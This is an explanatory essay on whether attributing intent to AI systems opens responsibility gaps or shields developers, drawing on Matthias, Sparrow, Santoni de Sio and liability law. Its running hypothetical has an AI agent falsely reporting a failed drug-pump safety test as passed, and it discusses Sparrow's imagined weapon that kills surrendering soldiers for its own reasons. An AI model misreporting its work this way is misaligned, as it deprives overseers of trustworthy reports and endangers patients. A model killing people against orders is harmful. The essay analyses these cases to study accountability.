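# Attributing intent to AI systems: does it open responsibility gaps or shield developers?

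## Responsibility, liability and what it means to say that a machine intended something

To attribute intent to an AI system is to describe its conduct in words people ordinarily reserve for one another, such as "knew", "chose" and "lied". Courts grade crimes by intent, and in everyday life people blame someone who meant harm more than someone who was careless. Attributing intent to an AI system that does harm, or that misleads the people who check it, can therefore change who ends up responsible. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which way responsibility shifts.

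Suppose a developer trains an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and sells it to a company that makes drug pumps for hospitals. The pump maker is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use. It has the agent run the safety tests on a new pump. One test fails, but the agent reports that it passed, and the pump goes on sale and gives a patient an overdose. The developer then explains, "The model chose to lie." The overseers, who have the job of checking, are the pump maker's safety engineers and the medical regulator.

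Perhaps the explanation is true. If the developer never trained the agent to falsify tests, the pump maker had no reason to doubt the report, and punishing a program makes little sense, there may be nobody to blame. This is usually called a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for machines that learn. It means a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible, and neither can the machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". The debate on autonomous weapons usually uses the term accountability gap for the narrower claim that, in practice, nobody can prosecute, sue or call to account any person or body for the harm.

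A liability shield is a rule, status or way of speaking that lets a developer, user or state escape blame by pointing to the machine. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give an example from American copyright law. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy masses of protected material. The copyright owner cannot sue a program. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction and could not supervise what followed. The developer can argue that it sells a general tool with plenty of lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang write that the AI's autonomy "becomes a shield" for both the user and the developer.

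Mukherjee and Chang also call this case a responsibility gap, and the copyright owner has no remedy under either name. People who call it a gap accept that the humans involved have a good excuse, while those who call it a shield suspect that they do not. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the dispute has become practical in Europe, where recent incidents with AI agents have intensified it. It now extends to harm that systems cause during testing, before they are put on the market.

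### Cause, blame, answering and preventing

The plainest sense of "responsible" is causal. The agent's false report helped cause the overdose, but so did the developer's training, the pump maker's decision not to repeat the tests and the regulator's approval. Blame requires more. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The humans in the pump example easily meet the first and third conditions. They can dispute the second, and saying "the model chose to lie" is mainly a way of disputing that they knew what could happen.

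Blame can be hard to assign even when no one says that a machine made a choice. The encyclopedia's standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person, because each mistake might not have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

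Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "the" responsibility gap is really several problems, because people can lack several different forms of responsibility. They distinguish four:

- **Culpability** is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, on the ground of intention, knowledge or control. AI opens a gap here when it makes outcomes so hard to predict that people who took part in a wrong have a legitimate excuse. The developer's engineers may truly have had no way to foresee the false report.
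- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. Their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic program reached its result. The engineer who released the pump is in the same position if she cannot tell the patient's family why a failed test counted as a pass.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of public bodies to explain and justify themselves before a forum that can question them, judge them and make them face consequences. The gap opens when discretion moves from officials to software experts and private contractors, whose work outsiders can hardly inspect. A regulator that relied on the agent's report without access to its logs would have this problem.
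- **Active responsibility** looks forward. It is the duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm, and it fails when people do not see the duty as theirs, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. At the pump maker, perhaps nobody thought that repeating the agent's tests was their job.

The developer's explanation bears only on culpability. Even if it is true and excuses the developer from blame for the lie, somebody still owes the patient an account of what happened, and somebody may have neglected to build a check that would have caught it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before learning machines did. They think that some of these gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. But they worry that when gaps become common, designers have less reason to take care, victims are less likely to get compensation, and people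 who want someone to blame may settle on a scapegoat. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes an "instinctive temptation" to look for a human scapegoat because nobody can conventionally hold an artificial system responsible for its intentions.

### What the law asks for

Legal liability does not follow moral blame closely. Many legal rules require a mental element, the state of mind that a person must have had before the law counts them guilty or liable, and criminal law is the most exacting. The American Law Institute, in its *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for the American states, distinguishes four such states. Take a manager at the developer who releases the agent:

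| State of mind | What it would mean for the manager |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Her conscious object is that the agent should falsify reports |
| Knowledge | She is aware that it is practically certain to do so |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will |
| Negligence | She is unaware of such a risk, but should be aware of it |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, and if a statute names no state of mind for an offence, negligence is not enough. The Code defines an act as a bodily movement and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. A program fits neither definition, whatever anyone believes about its intentions. The court asks what the manager knew about the agent, so the developer's explanation that "the model chose to lie"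 can backfire. If her staff had seen the agent falsify results during development, that explanation is evidence that she knew of the risk.

Civil law, under which victims sue for compensation, often requires less. Negligence here means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered harms that nobody set out to cause. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce found no conceptual reason why negligence law should not cover them. The patient's lawyers would ask whether a careful pump maker would have trusted the agent's report, and whether a careful developer would have looked for false reports before selling the agent. The Taskforce also saw room for a rule that helps with many hands, where several parties each broke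 a duty of care and contributed to one harm. A claimant may then sometimes succeed by showing that a party's breach materially contributed to the harm, without having to prove that the breach was necessary for it.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm regardless of the care taken. The claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A new EU directive extends this regime to software, including AI systems, for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, corrected the date by one day. Courts may order defendants to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if a defendant refuses. The patient can therefore win without proving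 what the agent, or anyone else, intended. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and Jahangir describes renewed calls for one.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. *Vicarious Liability*, from the casebook publisher H2O, gives the example of a McDonald's employee who carelessly spills hot coffee. The company might have to pay if the coffee lands on a customer, but not if the employee spills it on a relative at home, because the wrong must fall within the scope of the job. A machine's intentions could matter most in this doctrine, because American courts look partly to an employee's motive when deciding whether a wrong fell within that scope. If the law treated AI agents like employees, a developer could argue that its agent lied for ends of its own. The Taskforce thinks this argument would not arise in English law, because vicarious liability needs a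 wrongdoer who is personally liable and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can therefore be vicariously liable only for a human who misuses the system. The Taskforce adds that certain duties stay with whoever owes them, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A hospital that harms a patient through an AI tool will probably have to pay even if it used the tool carefully.

### Three ways to say that the machine meant it

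"The model chose to lie" can mean different things, and much of the quarrel over such sentences comes from running the meanings together.

Literal attribution is the claim that the system really has intentions or knowledge. Anyone who makes this claim is committed to a view about minds and would have to defend it against people who think no program has a mind.

Functional attribution is the claim that a system's behaviour meets a stated test for intent or deception, with no claim about an inner mind. A tester might count a report as deceptive if it contradicts a result in the agent's own log and if the agent files such reports more often when a failure would delay the pump's release. Mukherjee and Chang propose tests in this spirit for courts. They take a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard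 of care. They reject legal personhood for AI and intend the tests to help a judge examine the choices of the people who built and used the system.

As-if attribution is a legal rule that treats a system's conduct as though a human had done it with the usual state of mind. The rule implies nothing about the machine itself. Lawyers have long used similar fictions, and Mukherjee and Chang recall two. Roman law denied slaves legal personhood but held masters liable for their slaves' business dealings to the extent that the masters had authorised them. Modern criminal law imputes the intent of senior officers to the corporation. Mukherjee and Chang describe their own proposal in the language of legal fiction, but under it the court must still find the human fault.

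One can also decline to attribute intent to the machine. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, holds that the only intentions in a machine-learning system are human ones. People choose the training objective, select the data and deploy the system, and users write the prompts. He calls what the objective encodes a goal, and the human act of choosing it an intention. He compares a developer to the maker of a fair die, who did not choose any particular throw but did choose the odds, and is culpable according to what he knew or should have known about rare and harmful runs. By this reasoning, the pump agent's developer chose the odds of a false report. The chain from human to output would break only if a system replaced its objectives with ones that do not derive from human input, which Hilbert says no existing system can do.

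Hilbert's argument shows that there is always a human in the chain, but not that a human is always at fault. He grades responsibility by how foreseeable the harm was, so where nobody could have foreseen a kind of harm, the humans involved may bear none. He sees a related problem in proving fault inside an opaque model, and would shift the burden of proof to companies. He also suggests pooled funds like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries, often without a finding that the vaccine was the cause.

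Saying that a model chose to lie excuses its developer only if we also assume that the people behind a system are not responsible for what it decides for itself. This is called the exclusion assumption, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow relies on it in his argument about weapons that choose their own targets.

People can attribute intent to the machine whether or not any human has to answer for the harm, so there are four possible outcomes. The legal outcome of a case can differ from the moral one. For example, if strict liability makes the pump maker pay even though everyone took proper care, the law has treated the agent as a tool, and the patient is compensated but still has nobody to blame.

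| Outcome | Intent attributed to the machine? | The humans | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Yes | Excused | The court accepts that the model lied and dismisses the claim against the developer |
| Wrong charged to the humans | Yes | Liable | The court accepts that the model lied and makes the developer answer for the lie |
| Machine as tool | No | Liable | The court treats the agent as faulty test equipment, and the developer or the pump maker pays |
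| Gap | No | Not at fault | The court finds a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen, and the patient bears the loss |

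## Matthias's learning machines

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the things learning machines do, because nobody has enough control over them. His examples were modest and included an elevator, a cancer test and a toy dog. His argument depends only on control, so it does not require deciding whether machines can have intentions.

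### Control and the operating manual

In Matthias's account, holding a person responsible means either expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or regarding her as a proper target of reactions such as resentment, censure and praise. Both are fair only if she had control over her behaviour and its results, a requirement philosophers call the control condition. To have control, she must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among several available actions on the basis of those facts. Matthias applies this condition to both moral responsibility and legal liability, and rarely separates the two.

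With ordinary machines, the condition usually determines who is responsible for an accident. The operating manual lists what the device will do in response to the operator's actions, so she can predict and therefore control it, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows what a candle does, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

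Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. We would not blame the technician, and there is no one else to blame. Society shares the loss, for instance through taxes or insurance. This vehicle does not learn, so Matthias accepts that blameless accidents happened before learning machines existed.

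### Four machines

Matthias then gives the Mars vehicle a program that learns. The vehicle stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and steers around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It falls into a hole again. No command from the operator led it there. The programmer can reply that the method was correctly implemented and sound, since similar terrain usually produces similar images. The vehicle also relied on images it had collected after landing, which were not part of the program that left Earth.

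Adaptive elevators were already in regular use in 2004. They analyse the traffic in a building and adjust themselves to shorten waiting and travelling times. Matthias describes a tower with ninety floors and sixteen elevators where a conference occupies floor 34 for a week. A good system should start leaving idle cars at that floor and stop when the conference ends. Engineers cannot program this in advance, so the system has to discover it by trial and error, measuring the results and changing its own parameters. This method is known as reinforcement learning.

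Suppose the system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting and suffers a considerable loss. The building's staff could not realistically have supervised the elevators, because the controller works too fast and handles too many variables for a person to follow. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator had changed its parameters since the sale, so nobody at the factory could predict or control what it would do in a given situation. There may even be a mathematical proof that the method eventually reaches the shortest overall waiting time, but that would not rule out a long wait for one passenger.

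The rule about manuals does not settle this case. The elevator did not malfunction, because its manufacturer sold it as a system that learns by trial and error, and such a system has to make errors. The manufacturer also could not have told the operator in a manual to expect this behaviour. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this specific behaviour.

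His third example is a program, developed by Zhou and colleagues, that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. He imagines it in poor rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but took much less care to prevent false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer financially and emotionally. Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best he could by favoring the less dangerous kind of error. An expert can't check each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places that don't have one.

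The last machine is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. It could learn words and new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that discovers that galloping saves battery power. It gallops through the apartment, collides with a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, and leaves the question open.

These examples rest on different excuses. The makers of the Mars vehicle and the elevator say they could not have known. The cancer program's designer knew that false alarms would come, and preferred them to missed tumours. His defence is that he chose correctly and that people knew the program's limits in advance. The designer of a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off over burnt toast could say the same, even though a smoke alarm does not learn. The cancer program is therefore weak evidence for a responsibility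 gap that comes from learning.

### What the programmer loses

Matthias supports the examples by describing how programming has changed. The programmer loses something with each newer method and ends up as a "creator of software organisms".

| Method | What the programmer can still do | What the programmer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Code written line by line | Read, explain and correct every statement | Blame the program, since every error is the programmer's |
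| Expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules | Inspect and correct the rules and facts | Follow the order in which the system applies them |
| Neural network | Design the network and test it after training | Read what it has learned or failed to learn |
| Reinforcement learning during use | Sometimes prove that performance will approach an optimum | Check the behaviour fully, since it keeps changing, or remove all errors |
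| Genetic programming, in which programs evolve by variation and selection | Set up the simulated evolution | Write the resulting program or fix the form it takes |
| Autonomous agent, a program or robot that acts out in the world | Build it and release it | Watch it and always step in in time |

As the programmer's influence shrinks, the influence of the machine's surroundings grows, and those surroundings may include many unpredictable users. Matthias does not think we can give up such machines. Simple programs that someone can verify cannot explore planets or automate diagnosis, and he believes most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. Society must therefore find a way to address the responsibility gap in its moral practice and laws.

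Matthias's argument applies fully only to machines that keep learning after the sale. If the developer of the agent that falsified a pump's safety test had finished training it before the sale, nobody could have told from the network whether it would lie, but the developer could have given it results from failed tests and checked what it reported. If the agent had kept learning at the pump maker, the developer would have learned less from those tests about how it would behave on the day of the false report. For machines that stop learning before the sale, Matthias has shown that makers cannot tell from the network what the machine will do, which is a reason to test more.

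### An error of the machine, without any intention

Matthias does not claim that the elevator wanted to keep the executive waiting or knew that he was there. He declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because the gap "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship". The sandstorm excused the technician because he could not see the hole or react in time, and learning excuses the manufacturer for a similar reason. The argument would be just as good if the paper said "output" instead of "decision" throughout.

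But in his conclusion, Matthias writes that the errors of adaptive machines "must be attributed to the machine itself and not to its designer or operator". When the learning vehicle falls into a hole, he says the operator is obviously not responsible, because a decision by the control software caused the fall. Readers can easily take these sentences as moving the blame from people to the machine.

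They make better sense as claims about causes. Matthias says that an error in code written line by line is always the programmer's, and he is now describing errors that no programmer made. He cannot mean that the machine is to blame, because then somebody would be responsible and there would be no gap. He also does not argue for the exclusion assumption, which Sparrow needs for his argument about weapons.

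In Matthias's cases nobody is responsible, and that result doesn't depend on attributing intent to the machine. A developer therefore cannot use his argument just by saying "the model chose to lie". The developer would have to show that its staff could neither have known about such lies nor prevented them. Whether they could have known depends on exactly what they had to foresee.

### Which error must the maker foresee?

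Matthias requires the responsible person to know the particular facts, so he asks whether the manufacturer could predict the elevator's specific behaviour. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook (2025), challenges this standard with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He has no control during the seizure and could not have predicted when it would happen. But he knew that he might have one and what could happen if he did, and he was able to weigh that risk against his wish to drive. The chapter holds him responsible because he caused the injury by freely deciding to drive, knowing the risk.

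The chapter argues that the same reasoning covers someone who uses a self-driving car. She cannot predict whether or when it will hit a cyclist, but everyone can foresee that kind of accident, and if she has not thought of it, she should have. The chapter compares such users to an officer who gives a child soldier a gun. We do not excuse the officer just because he could not control what the child did next.

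Matthias's own footnotes lead in this direction. In one he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without properly advertising their dangers, though he adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. In another, on the cancer program, he says that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. In a third he considers known failure rates, such as 97% of elevators operating within 1% of their optimal performance, but dismisses them as useless for questions of responsibility because a statistic is no guarantee against errors.

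That seems mistaken. We don't require the epileptic driver to foresee his seizure with certainty. A failure rate is the information a manufacturer needs to decide whether to sell a machine, and someone who can make that decision knowing the rate can be held responsible for it.

The epilepsy case can wrongly suggest that foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame. Suppose medicine has kept the driver free of seizures for years and his doctor has cleared him to drive. He still knows that a small risk remains, but few people would blame him for an accident. Blame also depends on whether it was reasonable to run the risk, whether he took precautions and whether he warned those who should know. Lawyers ask similar questions about negligence. The elevator company does well by these standards, because although it can foresee that some passenger will wait too long, this is acceptable in exchange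 for shorter waits overall. The maker of the galloping dog does worse, because a toy that runs around an apartment may obviously run into a child, and a speed limit would have been an easy precaution.

A gap can still open for harm of a kind that nobody could foresee, as the chapter and Hilbert both accept. How much harm counts as unforeseeable depends on how one describes it. A developer can always foresee that an agent "may do something harmful", but that description is too general to suggest any precaution. No developer can foresee that the agent will falsify the pressure test of a certain pump on a certain Tuesday, so a description that narrow would excuse everyone. Useful descriptions fall between these, such as "the agent may report a failed test as passed". People will disagree about which of them a careful developer would have thought of, as they do about OpenAI's agents and the attack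 on the company Hugging Face in 2026.

### Replies that deny the gap

Some philosophers reject the control condition altogether. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, reports two early replies of this kind, both from 2008. Santoro and colleagues pointed out that we often hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control, as in strict liability. Nagenborg and colleagues argued that engineers are professionally responsible for dangerous products, even ones they cannot control. These replies work well against Matthias's claim about liability but less well against his moral claim. A company may have to compensate the executive on the 34th floor without having done anything wrong, so Matthias could accept that the company must pay and still say that nobody deserves blame.

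Johnson herself objects that Matthias treats the development of technology as if it must lead to machines that nobody understands. Development depends on funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public, and it can go in several directions. She cites a 2012 US Department of Defense report, which suggested that military research would focus less on making robots autonomous and more on supporting human decisions.

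Johnson also distinguishes two decisions that Matthias treats as one: releasing a machine that nobody can understand or control, and accepting that nobody has to answer for what it does. A society can demand an explanation from manufacturers no matter how their machines work. She worries that talk of an inevitable gap makes people comfortable with the second decision.

Johnson allows that a gap could arise but argues that human choices would cause it. Matthias also presents a choice between giving up the machines and facing the gap, but he considers giving them up unrealistic. Johnson's argument seems stronger. The elevator company could have sold a system that learns only within fixed limits, such as never letting a passenger wait longer than ten minutes, and it would have to explain why it did not.

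Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technological entities. He argues that we can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its bad habits, much as we do with each other. Of all these replies, his comes closest to giving the machine a share of the responsibility. The 2025 handbook chapter gives a reason to doubt his view. It argues that blaming something is pointless unless the blame can affect it physically or mentally, and that present machines can't be affected in either way. Retraining the elevator may improve it, but costs its manufacturer little and does nothing for the executive. If people accepted retraining as full accountability, it would shield the manufacturer.

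Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps do not exist, and they set out the reasoning formally in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024). They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but nobody can blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there is a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to assign it, and the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

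They think people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook one of two possibilities. Sometimes nobody is to blame because what happened was an accident, and sometimes somebody is to blame indirectly. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash, but he chose to get into the car. The person indirectly to blame can also be someone else, such as a saboteur who damages another person's car or an engineer whose negligence causes a self-driving car to crash. This rules out the crudest form of liability shield, because a person who sets up a machine to do wrong in order to escape blame is to blame for setting it up.

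The formal argument does not quite apply to Matthias. He never says that blame is fitting in the elevator case, only that the usual ways of assigning responsibility would produce an unjust result there, which is consistent. He could reply to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks that they call an accident what he calls a gap. But his sandstorm example makes it hard for him to reject their term, since he has no clear account of why a hole in a storm is an accident and a hole that the vehicle failed to recognise is a gap. Perhaps the difference is how often the errors happen, since society can absorb a few strange accidents, but learning machines will produce errors for as long as people use them.

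Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps. A machine has a control gap when it has less control than it should and so exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps, for instance through safety engineering or human control. The galloping dog has a control gap, but the elevator probably does not. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective. He would replace it with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

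In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that the problem is too many people being responsible. He borrows Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and called it bad luck. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. In Kiener's view, people have to answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

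Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that speeds up because its sensors mistake a gap in the fog for clear weather. It then skids and crashes because the owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both the engineer and the owner must answer for it, and so must testers, regulators and interface designers if they contributed. By the same test, the elevator's manufacturer owes the executive an explanation. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a learning machine frees its makers from having to answer for it, but it does not refute Matthias's point about blame. Of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish, Kiener fills the one in moral accountability but does not address the one in culpability.

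### Would a gap be so bad?

Other writers accept that there may be gaps and ask what harm they do. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that people who are injured want to see a culprit punished. As robots cause more injuries, these people will often find no suitable target, because a robot cannot deserve punishment and its makers may have done nothing to deserve it. Danaher feared that the public would turn on scapegoats or lose trust in the law, though he also saw an opportunity for those who want societies to rely less on retribution. The formal argument against responsibility gaps does not rule out this gap between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves, because the gap does not depend on blame being fitting.

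Peter Königs is less worried about responsibility gaps. In a 2022 article, he asks those who do worry to say when the gaps occur and why they would matter, and he finds the usual answers to the second question unconvincing. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody can coherently hold this position. He compares a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved to a calamity that bothers no one. But this objection is mostly about words, since Königs could drop the word "gap", say that sometimes nobody is to blame, and ask again why that is so bad.

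The 2025 handbook chapter tries to answer Matthias by asking what blame is for. One purpose is prevention. If a program wrongly blocks workers' accounts, an engineer may be able to fix it so that the error does not recur, even if nobody is punished. Another purpose is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a funeral can do even if there is no culprit. The argument about prevention assumes that somebody has a duty to make the repair and a reason to do it. Fear of liability is one such reason, and a company that expects no consequences may leave the elevator as it is.

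Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the problem lies entirely in how we think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. They suggest that a key question is how much weight to give to the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Matthias had mentioned these attitudes and the duty to explain oneself as two ways of understanding responsibility, and then applied the same condition to both. Much of the later disagreement comes from separating the two, as in the case of Kiener's lorry driver, who owes an explanation but does not deserve resentment.

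Danaher later came to welcome some gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) starts from situations in which moral demands conflict and every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. Whoever chooses has to live with the choice, and handing it to a machine can spare people that burden, but only if we do not then look for a human to blame for what the machine chose. This is a reason to tolerate a gap in a few hard cases, when people have openly decided to delegate. It does not excuse the maker of a galloping robot dog, and a hospital that let a program allocate its ventilators would still have to explain to the families why it had done so.

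## Sparrow's weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) holds that armies may not use a weapon that regularly leaves nobody to blame for the deaths it causes. He applies this to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human approval. If such a weapon committed a war crime, he argues, there would be nobody we could fairly put on trial. Matthias had reached a similar conclusion about elevators because their makers lacked control over them, whereas Sparrow relies on the idea that the weapon acts on its own beliefs and desires.

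### A war crime with a motive

In Sparrow's case, a military aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the weapon knew what would happen and had not misread the scene or confused its orders. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted to frighten other enemy soldiers, test its weapons or avenge robots the enemy had destroyed. None of these reasons justifies the killing, and a human who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

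Sparrow acknowledges that no weapon in 2007 fitted this description. His argument concerns later machines that act on internal states resembling beliefs, desires and values, and that revise those states as they learn. At the time, one cruise missile could already pick a target after reaching its area of operations, and the US Air Force was developing a munition that would search 33 square miles and choose between three warhead configurations. He thinks such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

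The manager of the US Army's main robotics programme assured Sparrow that a human would approve every decision to fire. Sparrow doubts that this can last, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, enemies will attack the communication links, and once one country removes the human, others will have a powerful incentive to follow. Even a human who makes the final decision may depend on a machine. Sparrow asks whether we can hold a fighter pilot responsible for firing on an aircraft that an AI system labelled as hostile, if the label was wrong or deliberately misleading. The engineers who released the drug pump because of an agent's false report are in a similar position.

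### Why somebody must answer for the dead

Sparrow's argument, unlike Matthias's elevator example, depends on a premise from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs how people may fight. Sparrow says that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and for what reasons. And if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes, he argues, nobody could prosecute them, and armies would behave worse.

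Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly take the blame for them. He objects to weapons whose nature makes this the typical result. He sees a similar fault in anti-personnel mines, because no one takes responsibility for deciding which people they kill.

### The programmer, the officer and the machine

Sparrow would blame the programmers for the bombing if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

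Armed forces would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do for artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and an officer accepts that risk when she orders fire. Sparrow agrees that this comparison would probably be close enough if autonomy meant only that people cannot always predict what the weapon will do. But smart weapons are meant to hit the right targets more reliably than artillery does, and they differ from it because they choose targets themselves. The officer's orders influence the choice without determining it. If the weapon really makes the choice, Sparrow says, we cannot hold her responsible for the deaths.

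Here Sparrow disagrees with Matthias, who thought unpredictability was a sufficient excuse. Sparrow thinks the officer would still be responsible if the weapon were merely unpredictable, and that she escapes responsibility only because the weapon made the decision itself.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. In Sparrow's view, to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper target of punishment or reward, and he assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock the weapon's wages if it earned any, lock it up, give it electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. This might satisfy a desire for revenge, but Sparrow doubts that a machine would suffer in the way punishment requires. A grieving relative would not accept that a weapon with unoiled gears is suffering. For the penalties to count as punishment, we would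 have to be able to feel sympathy for the machine and, if it turned out to be innocent, feel that we owed it recompense.

A machine that met this standard would be a moral person. We would then have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, so the main reason for sending machines to war would disappear. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet the standard, though he does not try to prove it. Erskine, in *AI and the future of IR*, says it should be uncontroversial that today's AI systems, including ChatGPT and an armed robotic sentry tested between North and South Korea, are not moral agents.

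Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier. Children make choices, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but children don't understand the morality of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Simple devices have so little autonomy that the people who use them remain responsible, and adults have enough to bear responsibility themselves. An agent in the blurred region between the two has too much autonomy for others to answer for it and too little to answer for itself. Sparrow expects military robots to enter this region and stay there for the foreseeable future. An army could still decide to blame the commanding officer every time, but it would then punish her for things she could not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

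### Does a free choice clear everyone else?

Sparrow clears both the programmer and the officer of responsibility through the exclusion assumption, which holds that when an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions". He offers little argument for this beyond saying that an autonomous agent's actions originate with the agent.

Suppose a woman pays a man to shoot her husband. The man could have refused, but he wanted the money. Both are fully responsible for the murder, even though she paid him and he chose freely to do it. If blame were a fixed quantity divided among the culprits, ten people who committed a murder together would each bear only a tenth of the guilt.

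Sparrow partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he calls his principle an oversimplification and grants that others can share responsibility for an outcome, for instance by assisting the agent or creating the circumstances in which it acts. But he maintains that because the agent is the author of the action, others can't be blamed for the action itself. He could say that the wife is to blame for hiring the killer and for her husband's death, but that only the killer is to blame for the shooting. That may be right, but it doesn't help his argument, because his condition for just war is that someone can be responsible for the deaths. An officer who is responsible for the soldiers' deaths because she sent the weapon meets that condition, even if the bombing was in some sense the weapon's own act.

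The hired killer is an easy case because the wife wanted her husband dead, whereas Sparrow's officer did not want the prisoners dead. A military commander is a closer comparison. If a soldier chooses to shoot prisoners, people still blame a commander who knew he was likely to do it and let him guard them anyway. The law of war also holds superiors responsible if they had effective control over the offenders, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials held commanders partly responsible for the behaviour of their troops, and sometimes held the troops responsible too. So somebody else can be to blame for what an agent does by its own choice.

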